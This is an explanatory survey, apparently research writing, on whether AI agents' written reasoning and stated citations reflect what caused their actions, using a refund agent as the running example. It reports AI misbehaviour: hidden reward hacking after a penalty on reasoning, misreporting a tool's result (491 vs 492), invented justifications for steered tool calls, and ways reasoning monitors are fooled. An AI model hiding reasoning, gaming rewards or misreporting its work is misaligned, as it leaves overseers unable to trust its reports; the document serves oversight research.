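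A hint test therefore estimates how often a model mentions a cue that influenced it, but not how often it credits a cue that made no difference. The test also becomes less informative when models stop following hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. The forum post, however, disputes that such tests have stopped working.

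Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. In one test they cut the reasoning off partway and asked for an answer, and in another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing or damaged text to reach it.

These tests can easily mislead an auditor, because a record can affect a refund along two routes:

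```
record → written reasoning → refund
record → refund
```

Editing the agent's written reasoning tests only whether the refund depends on that reasoning. An agent could fail this test even though its check works, because it ignores what it wrote and responds directly to the record, which is still in the conversation. Another agent could pass even though its check is useless, because it follows its written reasoning closely but writes "the record shows a duplicate" whatever the record contains.

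### Cues that arrive in a tool result

Hint tests usually put the cue in the user's message, but a refund agent's evidence arrives in a tool result. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two locations in 15 open-weight models. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue revealed the user's political leaning, either in a short summary or through raw material such as emails and browsing history. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call they had written into the conversation beforehand.

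Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning included a stated intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference, and didn't count a bare mention of the cue. Among answers that matched the preference, this intention appeared less often for all 15 models when the cue came from a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and up to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. It also appeared less often for every model when the preference had to be inferred from raw material.

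Reasoning that doesn't mention the user's preference may sometimes be accurate. Each question has two sides, so an answer can match the preference by coincidence, with no influence to report. The researchers reduced the number of coincidental matches by keeping only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Even so, if cues in tool results have less influence, a larger share of the matching answers will be coincidences. Across the 15 models, answers matched the preference 58% of the time with a summary in the user's message and 43% with raw material in a tool result, so coincidence could explain part of the gap in reporting. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation for the GPT-OSS models, whose answers often matched the preference although their reasoning seldom mentioned an intention to tailor them.

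Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, but this didn't reliably help. They measured the share of cued runs in which the answer matched the preference but the reasoning stated no intention to tailor it. The gap in this share between cues in tool results and cues in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unacknowledged matches became more common when the cue was in the user's message.

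The reasoning also did little to help other models detect tailoring. GPT-5.6-Luna could distinguish tailored answers from others moderately well without the reasoning. Adding the reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, but had no detectable effect when the cue was in a tool result. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, rose by 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

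The omission rates may not apply to refunds. Training may discourage a model from saying that it is tailoring a political answer to its reader, but operators generally want an agent to cite the charge record. The more likely risk with a refund agent is that it cites the record too readily.

### Checklists that agree with the decision

An operator could replace free-form reasoning with a checklist that asks whether the charge is a duplicate, whether it is eligible and whether the amount matches. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on structures like this, using four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into a decision. In one, the model marks each item on a chemistry grading rubric true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to a score. The others use yes-or-no questions for fact-checking, a database query for checking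 a statement against a table, and a list of variable values for predicting a program's output.

The model first writes both the structure and a decision. The researchers then edit the structure, leave the original task in view, and ask for the decision again. If m is the model's structure, y its decision, and C the rule, then the model is consistent when

C(m) = y

With an edited structure m* and a new decision y*, the stricter test requires

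C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*

Someone reading an ordinary trace can check only the first condition. The gap is the share of cases that meet the first condition minus the share that meet both. Across 12 models, it averaged roughly 20 percentage points on three of the tasks and 7 on the table task. The smaller gap on the table task isn't reassuring, because the models' decisions agreed with their own queries in only about 29% of cases there.

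The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest gap in the main results. When predicting program outputs, it was consistent in 74% of cases but met both conditions in only 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the output directly from the program, bypassing their written steps. A refund agent could likewise read "duplicate" straight from the record without using its checklist. That wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because if someone edits the checklist to contradict the record, following the record may be the better decision.

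The researchers then had eight of the models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule. In fact-checking, gaps of up to 0.63 fell to 0.03 or less for every model. The 0.63 gap was for Qwen3-8B, but the main results give 0.41 for that model on the same task, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. In chemistry grading, two small models still had gaps of 0.18 and 0.26.

This improvement is impressive engineering but weak evidence that the models' own decisions had depended on their checklists. With the tool, a model only has to copy the edited checklist into a tool call, and the rule determines the decision. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule. That is plausible for adding up a weighted rubric, but less so for fact-checking, which involves at most seven yes-or-no answers. For fact-checking, they also suggest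 that models tend to keep a verdict once they have chosen it. The tool also doesn't ensure that the checklist is true. If the agent ticks "duplicate" without reading the record, the tool will approve the refund.

Stronger instructions gave mixed results. Told to treat the structure as "the ultimate truth", Qwen3-8B met both conditions more often in grading (63% of cases, up from 52%) but less often in fact-checking (21%, down from 31%). Training the model to follow edited structures worked better in grading, where the figure rose to 73%. In fact-checking, however, the same training produced a misleading improvement:

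| Qwen3-8B on fact-checking | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 63% | 92% |
| Decision agrees with the model's own checklist | 72% | 93% |
| Decision also follows an edited checklist | 31% | 29% |

The test with edited checklists shows no improvement in the model's use of its checklist after training. An auditor who read traces from before and after training would probably infer otherwise, because they would see better decisions and more consistent checklists.

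### Easy decisions and hard ones

Whether a model follows its own reasoning depends partly on how hard it finds the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model went on to a wrong answer, which they interpret as following the error:

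| Model | School arithmetic | Multiple-choice knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The arithmetic errors were changed numbers or operations, while most of the others were false statements, so the type of error might have explained the pattern. Jia and Mu tested this with Gemma. False statements in school arithmetic still led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so in 64.5%. Among the multiple-choice questions, which all had the same format, the rate also ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in the "global facts" category.

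The figure for hard reasoning is probably too high. In a random sample that two people labelled by hand, Gemma followed the error in 24% of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The hand-labelled figures were 15% for multiple-choice knowledge and zero for school arithmetic, so the three kinds of task stayed in the same order. DeepSeek's model, which learned from a larger reasoning model, fits the pattern less well. All three models are small, so a task that is hard for them may be easy for a current agent.

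When the model still reached the right answer, it might have detected and corrected the error, or it might have ignored the damaged step. The automatic judge couldn't reliably distinguish the two. It classed between 4% and 89% of the correct continuations as ignoring the error, depending on how its instructions were worded. Silent recoveries from false tool results are ambiguous for the same reason.

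Issuing a refund when a record reads "duplicate" is a very easy decision. If agents rely less on their written reasoning when a decision is easy, the sentence "so I will refund" probably has little effect on the action. The written reasoning is more likely to matter in complicated cases, such as when several records conflict.

### Reasons that cite evidence the agent didn't need

Few studies come close to measuring false citation. The closest, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), tests whether models need the reasoning steps they write. The researchers removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed (necessity). They also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it gave the original answer (sufficiency).

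For many of the 16 models, removing any single step of the stated reasoning rarely changed the answer. Across 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer less than 2% of the time. In one answer, it cited a raised count of a type of white blood cell as a sign of an embolism or allergy. If removing that sentence leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the diagnosis may not have depended on the finding.

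But a low necessity score can also mean that the reasons were redundant. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps to classify the film review "very, very slow" as negative. Removing any one step left the answer unchanged, and each step alone was enough to produce it. Likewise, an agent that cites the ledger may be giving a true reason even if the payment processor's log would have been enough.

Some of the high scores are also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty report that when o4-mini classified reviews as positive or negative, its steps were necessary 88.3% of the time, and a single step was sufficient only 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, random guessing would reproduce the original answer about half the time. A likely explanation is that the model often gave no usable answer when its reasoning was incomplete, and the scoring counted this as a change.

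Two smaller experiments are more useful for thinking about refunds. In the first, 3% to 18% of three models' steps were necessary when reviews contained one clear cue, compared with 28% to 35% when the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story". A refund agent's reasoning may likewise matter more when the record contradicts the customer. In the second, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of necessary steps barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. An operator who asks an agent to justify each check may just get longer justifications.

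Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't measure whether the agent falsely cited a tool result. If a researcher deletes "the record shows a duplicate" from the reasoning, the agent can still read the record. The refund might go ahead because the agent was using the record, as it had stated.

*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 workshop proposal, comes closer to the setting an auditor cares about. It would hold the evidence fixed and compare agents that write reasoning, agents that only answer, and agents whose reasoning the experimenter has edited. The outcome is groundedness, meaning whether the evidence supports the final answer. The abstract reports no results. A positive result would show that writing out certain steps helps agents give supported answers. It wouldn't show whether a piece of evidence had the effect an agent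 attributed to it, because evidence can support an answer without influencing it.

Other experiments contain individual false citations, such as DeepEyes's verdict on the glove and the booking agent's unseen payment confirmation, but these cases don't show how often false citations occur.

An auditor can estimate how often an agent cites a result that its action didn't depend on by altering the record and re-running the agent. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 19 of 20 runs when the record is marked "duplicate" and in 18 of 20 when it is marked "not duplicate", and cites the record every time it refunds a duplicate. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that such a refund needed the "duplicate" result between 0.05 and 0.11, so the agent would have issued 89% to 95% of these refunds without the result it cited. If only 2 of the 20 "not duplicate" runs ended in a refund, that share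 would be 5% to 11%. These figures are rough with only 20 runs for each marking, and they count a citation as false even when other evidence would have been enough by itself.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Reasoning that fails a faithfulness test can still be informative. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests to incomplete reasoning. An explanation can leave out one influence and describe others correctly. The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues more broadly against dismissing written reasoning in general, while accepting that it doesn't always reflect how a model solved a problem.

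Hint tests may also make stated reasoning look less reliable than it usually is. A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* pointed out that following a simple hint takes very little reasoning. A model can do it in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, without writing anything down. But in a long chain of dependent steps, the model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later.

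METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's June–August 2025 progress report, when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. The reasoning didn't need to be complete or honest for this purpose, as long as it included the steps the model took to use the clue.

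METR's result is a good reason to save and read an agent's reasoning, particularly on difficult tasks. It is consistent with Jia and Mu's finding that Gemma and Llama followed their written steps more closely on harder questions. It is less useful for reasoning like "the record shows a duplicate, so I will refund", because the model can make that decision without writing anything.

METR's argument applies better to a more complicated refund. Suppose the agent has to calculate a partial refund from three charges, two earlier credits and an exchange rate. If it can't do the calculation without writing out the intermediate figures, and those figures could only have come from the records, the reasoning is strong evidence that the records influenced the amount. The agent could still have decided to give some refund before it opened the records.

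The boundary between easy and hard tasks also moves as models improve. The larger models tested by Somov and colleagues seem to have predicted program outputs without relying on the steps the models wrote. New designs may move the boundary further. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets the model work outside the usual sequential reasoning. If such a model can do more of a hard calculation internally, METR's finding may not apply to it, and someone would have to repeat the test.

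### Training that changes what models write

Training can also weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The penalty gave the model an incentive to avoid such shortcuts, but also to stop writing about them.

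Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned its reward hacks stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

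The 61% drop is in wording, not in the number of openly discussed hacks. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects the number of hacks, then silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Google's accident produced omissions, and rewarding an agent for explaining its checks might produce false citations by the same mechanism. If graders prefer refunds that come with "I verified the record", the agent can get a better grade by writing that sentence, whether or not a bad record would have stopped it from issuing the refund. Google's run didn't test this, but operators who grade agents on their explanations have good reason to check for it.

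Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### What a stated reason adds to a trace

The value of a stated reason depends on how often the agent would write it in each case. The likelihood ratio is

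P(cites the record | the refund depended on it) / P(cites the record | the refund didn't depend on it)

The top figure is one minus the omission rate. The bottom figure is the rate at which the agent cites a record that made no difference. Here are three hypothetical agents:

| Cites the record when it mattered | Cites the record when it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 20 |
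| 98% | 10% | 9.8 |
| 98% | 90% | 1.09 |

The agent in the top row would do badly on a hint test because it leaves out the record in 80% of the cases where the record mattered. But when it does cite the record, that is strong evidence that the record mattered. The agent in the bottom row almost never leaves out a record that mattered, but its citations are almost no evidence that the record did. Hint tests estimate only the first column, so they can't distinguish the second agent from the third.

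A refund agent is probably closest to the bottom row. It has just read a record that supports the refund, so it would naturally cite that record to justify paying, whatever led to the decision. None of these studies measures the second column for agents that have just run a check. Until someone measures it for a particular agent, an auditor who reads "I checked the record, so I will refund" should hardly change their estimate of how likely it is that the refund depended on the record.

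Other statements can be much more informative. If the agent writes "I couldn't find the record, but the customer seems honest" and then pays, it probably didn't require the record. Two Qwen models noted in their reasoning that a tool's number conflicted with their own calculation, then gave the tool's number anyway. Their final answer alone couldn't have shown that they had registered the conflict. Reasoning can also reveal that the agent is wrong about what its evidence supports, for example if it cites charge C1 while refunding C2.

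A stated reason also helps an auditor design an experiment. If the agent writes that it is issuing a refund because the charge is a duplicate and the customer has been loyal for ten years, the auditor can change each of those facts separately. If the refund rate stays at 0.95 when the record says "not duplicate" but drops to 0.20 when the customer's account is a week old, the auditor can believe the reason about loyalty but not the one about the duplicate charge.

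## Evidence from inside the model

An agent's written reasoning is part of its output, but someone with access to the model can look instead at the calculations behind a refund. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds to the numbers in it. The numbers at a given token and layer are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model turns them into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

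| Method | What it can show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain certain information | Activations from many labelled runs and a small classifier |
| Patching or ablation | Changing some activations changes the output | The ability to overwrite activations, carefully matched inputs, and a run for each change |
| Attribution graph | An estimated path from the input to one output token | The model's weights, extra components trained to break its calculations into features, and a researcher to interpret each graph |
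| Activation oracle | A description in words of what an activation may represent | The model's activations, a trained copy of the model to describe them, and other methods to check the descriptions |

### Probes that predict a tool call

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes on two models to predict tool calls before the models had written any reasoning. Across two benchmarks, the AUROC was above 0.95 for three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 for the fourth. The early prediction matched a prediction made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the decision or the early probe was wrong.

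An auditor could train a similar probe to predict a refund from the agent's activations before the lookup, but a correct prediction wouldn't prove that the agent had already decided. If genuine complaints are more convincing, the probe could predict the refund from the complaint alone, even if the agent always follows the record. The auditor would need to look at runs where the record contradicts the complaint.

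To find out whether the early signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed it. They took the average activation before a tool call, subtracted the average before a response without one, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations:

h′ = h + α(μ_tool − μ_no tool)

Steering means adding a vector, multiplied by a number α, to a model's internal activations. Here, a positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest setting with reasoning switched on, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

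In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted that the request was about playing music, not the volume, but still concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Two language models classified many such pairs of responses. On one benchmark, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions.

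These cases show that a model can write plausible reasons for a tool call that an experimenter induced. The reasoning may still have helped produce the call. Steering turned 62% of this model's no-tool decisions into calls when reasoning was on, compared with 29% when it was off.

Other researchers have predicted and changed tool choices in similar ways. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering switched the full name of the chosen tool for 56% to 78% of held-out tool pairs across eight models. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) used steering to correct some unnecessary and some missing calls. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that the prompt around a request creates a default tendency to call a tool, which the request can suppress. An agent might therefore look something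 up largely because its prompt encourages tool calls. But none of these experiments tests what the agent does with the result.

### Changing activations and measuring the action

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines activation patching as replacing a component's output on one prompt with its output on a different prompt, then measuring the change in the model's output. For the refund agent, the two prompts could differ only in the record's status, "duplicate" in one and "separate" in the other.

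Suppose the refund probability is 0.95 when the record's status is "duplicate" and 0.10 when it is "separate". The researcher runs the "separate" prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the corresponding activation from the "duplicate" run. If the refund probability rises to 0.70, the patch restores (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 71%, of the difference. Repeating this at other layers and tokens shows where in the model the record's status affects the decision.

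If an agent refunds with probability 0.95 in one case and 0.90 in the other, patching has almost no difference to restore. Patching therefore needs a difference in behaviour, which an auditor could find more easily by altering the record and re-running the agent. Patching adds information about where in the model the difference arises.

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) used both methods on agents that had to find the right place in a codebase. The researchers added a line to the prompt that named either the right location or a wrong one, and both versions had the same number of tokens. On 88% to 95% of eligible tasks, this change shifted three Qwen3 models' preference between the two locations by more than one logit, which multiplies the odds by at least 2.7.

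The researchers then ablated (removed) attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the 32-billion-parameter model, removing the ten heads with the largest patching effects lowered the share of first actions directed at the right location by 17 percentage points more than removing random heads did (95% interval, 9 to 24 points). This comparison counted only well-formed tool calls.

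The smaller models gave less useful results. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ablation changed the logits but not the action. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the heads that carried the evidence were also needed to write any tool call, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of losing the evidence from the effect of general damage. A refund experiment could easily have the same problem. If an ablation stops the agent from writing valid calls, the refund rate will fall even if the agent never used the record.

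The result from the largest model is close to what an auditor needs because it links particular components to the use of evidence in an action. But the researchers had put that evidence in the prompt as a line of text, so the agent hadn't gathered it through its own check.

### Whether activations encode which call feeds which

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied links between an agent's tool calls. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer service agent for a simulated shop. They counted call i as feeding call j if at least four consecutive characters of i's output appeared in j's arguments. For example, the agent might copy an identifier returned by a user lookup into an order lookup. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls in the 105 runs, 286 had such a link.

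A probe trained on the activations at the ends of the two calls predicted the links better than several simpler methods:

| Information used to predict a link | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Order of the calls | 0.792 |
| Order and tool names | 0.823 |
| Order, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Activations | 0.869 |

With randomly shuffled labels, the average AUROC was 0.491. The activations therefore contain information about the links, though much of it is also available from the order of the calls and the tools' names. An auditor with the trace wouldn't need the probe to find these particular links, because the labels came from matching text in the trace.

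Sun and Kazakov also tested what the probe responds to. Swapping one identifier in a result for another valid one barely changed the probe's predicted links (an effect size of 0.06), while emptying a result changed them a lot (0.87). They conclude that the probe tracks the structure of the calls and not specific values. However, only 32 of the 120 swaps affected a field that a later call would use, so the swap test could have missed a small effect. For a refund, the value matters most. A probe that gives the same reading for "duplicate" and "not duplicate" could show that the refund call used the lookup, but not that the agent would have stopped at a bad result.

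The causal test used 80 pairs of cases that differed by one link. Patching the activations at the earlier call shifted the probe's reading at a later call by less than 0.01 and never changed the agent's next call. The same happened with Llama 3.3 70B. Information about the links therefore travels through the model, but the experiment doesn't show that it controls the action.

The probing result has better evidence of generalising than the causal one, since the patching experiments covered only the shop. Sun and Kazakov also tested indirect links, where one call feeds another through calls in between. In the shop, activations improved the AUROC by an average of 0.155 over call order alone. The gain was 0.161 on ToolHop and 0.060 on ComplexFuncBench, two other benchmarks with several dependent calls. There was no gain on TaskBench, where the model plans all its calls at once and their order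 already predicts most links.

Sun and Kazakov's definition of a link also leaves out the case this kind of audit is about, where the agent makes a call because an earlier result allowed it. The definition covers values that one call passes to another. Their probe could detect that the refund amount came from the record, but it wasn't trained to detect that the agent paid because the charge was a duplicate. Taint trackers that follow only copied values have the same gap.

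### Removing concepts that reasoning and answers share

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features from a long learned list, with only a few active at a time. Many features correspond roughly to recognisable concepts, so researchers can remove one concept and leave most of the others in place.

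Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used SAEs to compare a model's direct answer to a question with its answer after written reasoning. They recorded the features active at the answer in each case, found the ones that appeared in both, and subtracted these shared features from the activation for the direct answer. Their measure is the resulting fall in the answer's probability:

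Δp = P(answer | original activation) − P(answer | activation without the shared features)

The experiments tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Removing the shared features usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, while removing the same number of other features at random had almost no effect. The result held when the total size of the change was also matched.

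Feature similarity was a poor guide to effect. Answers with above-median similarity had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An auditor who finds a "duplicate charge" feature active during both the agent's reasoning and its refund therefore can't assume that the feature influenced the refund. Some features with a large effect didn't correspond to anything in the written reasoning.

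The effect also varied by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so an auditor who tested only one layer could reach the wrong conclusion.

The study included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. The model may not have needed written reasoning for these questions, and the question itself could have activated the same features in both cases. Δp therefore shows that the direct answer relied on concepts that were also active after reasoning, but not that the reasoning supplied them. None of the models used a tool. An equivalent test for a refund would remove the features for the record's status just before the agent acts and check whether it still issues the refund.

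### Two routes to the number 491

An attribution graph estimates how features affect one another as the model produces a particular output token. Researchers first train components that describe the model's calculations in terms of features. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* then computes the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every later feature and on the output logits. The graph also includes "error nodes" for the part of the calculation that the features don't capture. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers remove the weaker connections and interpret the rest.

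Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the closest published case to a failed verification step. An automated audit found that the model sometimes misreported surprising tool results. In one test, the code tool returned 492 for a simple problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491.

Anthropic's attribution graph showed two competing routes to the answer. The first ran from the tool result through a feature for numbers ending in 92, and favoured 492. The second started in the user's question, where the model had already computed the answer before it called the tool, and ran through a feature for numbers ending in 91. The model drew on both routes, but its answer followed the earlier calculation.

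The trace shows that the tool returned 492 and the model reported 491, so the model didn't copy the tool's number. But the model might have misread the result, recalculated the answer after seeing it, deliberately misled the user, or already had the answer before the call. The graph is evidence for the last explanation.

The graph also shows that the tool result influenced the model without changing its answer. Suppose the earlier calculation adds 5 to the logit for 491, the tool result adds 3 to the logit for 492, and the two numbers are otherwise equally likely. If these are the only options, the model answers 491 with probability 0.88. On a harder problem, the earlier calculation might add only 2, and the model would then report the tool's number with probability 0.73. A model can therefore give its own answer on one problem and the tool's answer on another through the same two routes.

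If the tool had returned 491, the trace would have looked like an accurate report of a useful check, even though the earlier calculation might have been enough to produce the answer. A graph of that run would show both the calculation and the tool's result favouring 491, but it wouldn't show whether the model needed the tool. To find out, a researcher would have to block one of these routes or change the tool's result. Rigging the tool changed its result and so exposed the discrepancy.

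The graph's estimates are also less certain than the result of an actual intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the case and explains that the graph estimates causal effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Neither account mentions blocking the earlier calculation to see whether the model would still report 492. In the study of coding agents, a related gradient method agreed only moderately with actual patches, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.61.

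Standard attribution graphs also don't fully explain how a tool result reaches an answer. Attention moves information from one token to another, and early graphs took attention patterns as given. They could show that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's, but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to explain those patterns and add them to the graphs.

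### Signs of deception after the answer

In the 491 case, the graph pointed to a more ordinary cause than deliberate deception. The researchers had suspected that the model was misleading the user on purpose because Anthropic's first analysis found active features related to bugs and deception. But the deception features were active on tokens after the model had given its answer. A model writes one token at a time, so activity that begins after "491" can't have caused the model to write it.

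The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For the token after "491", it wrote, "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model they were studying write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the model probably recognised the discrepancy only after giving the answer. The simulated user replies are fairly weak evidence for this, since users also question correct answers, and 491 was correct.

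Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same order of events with a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An NLA consists of two trained copies of a model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, by minimising the squared difference

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) its description and R the reconstruction. In the 491 case, the descriptions referred to deception at the misreported answer but not at the tokens before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The system prompt in this test was unusual. It described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, while instructing the model to report results accurately.

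The absence of earlier references to deception is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a plan. In a different test, the model wrote that it suspected an evaluation, yet the NLA's descriptions of tokens right beside that statement didn't mention the suspicion. The descriptions can therefore also miss an intention that the model hasn't expressed.

NLA descriptions also often include invented details that aren't in the conversation, though their broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles that answer a researcher's questions about an activation. Rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by as much as 10 percentage points, and one oracle gave a confident, made-up explanation unrelated to the conversation. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the agent relied on the record, a "yes" may only be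 a plausible guess. The auditor should treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the record.

A later case resembles a refund agent that acts on an empty result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a model that was asked about an image that wasn't there and invented a description. Its reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active at the time. This suggests that the model had information about the missing image and answered anyway. The case involved no tool, and an active feature alone doesn't show what effect the information had. In a refund run, a similar feature could alert an auditor to a lookup that returned nothing, but the trace would already show the empty result.

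### Long runs, damaged models and closed weights

Most of these methods examine a small part of the calculation at a time. An attribution graph usually explains one output token, but a refund call contains many, and the agent may have made the decision much earlier. If the agent announced the refund before making the call, a graph could trace the call mainly to that announcement, and the researcher would need another graph to explain the announcement. Long runs also add tokens and active features to each graph, which makes it harder to interpret.

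NLAs take a lot of compute for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they generate hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a long transcript. At 300 tokens per description, describing a 20,000-token agent run at a single layer would take 6 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sampled 50 tokens from each response when they looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. A sample that small could easily miss the few tokens where an agent decides to make a payment.

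Interventions can also put the model in a state that no real input would produce. For example, a patch may combine activations from a record marked "duplicate" with others from a record marked "separate". In the coding study, patching failed its preset test in both Gemma models because the patches were incomplete: information about the original text re-entered at later layers.

Steering can cause more general damage. Anthropic used steering to try to suppress Claude Opus 4.8's internal signs that it was being tested, and this increased misaligned behaviour. But steering along any of the directions the researchers tried also made the model's output measurably worse. Control vectors made from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, generally had smaller effects of the same kind. Without these controls, the researchers would have attributed too much of the change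 to the concept they meant to suppress. An auditor who steers a refund agent away from "duplicate" would need to check that an unrelated vector doesn't also stop the refund.

Outside auditors often can't use these methods, because they require access to a model's activations and usually its weights. Anthropic ran the analyses of Claude Opus 4.6's internals itself. With open-weight models, anyone with enough computing power can do similar work, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs for several of them. Neuronpedia, an online platform for this kind of research, lists Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B among the models that *circuit-tracer* supports, both much smaller than the models behind many commercial agents. Neuronpedia's review of independent versions of attribution graphs describes generally sensible results, though some pieces were missing and researchers couldn't interpret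 some components.

An auditor without access to the model's internals can still test for dependence by altering the lookup's result and re-running the agent. Internal methods are most useful after such a test shows that the agent ignores its check and the auditor wants to find out why.

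## Systems that make the action depend on the check

The methods so far all test whether an agent's action depended on the evidence when the agent could have acted without it. A developer can instead build the refund tool so that it pays only if the lookup has returned the right result.

### A refund that needs a permit

In this sketch, the lookup issues a signed permit when the record meets the conditions for a refund:

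```
def lookup(charge_id):
    record = ledger.read(charge_id)
    if record.status == "duplicate" and record.eligible:
        permit = sign(charge=charge_id,
                      amount=record.amount,
                      expires=now() + minutes(5))
        return record, permit
    return record, None                   # a record, but no permit

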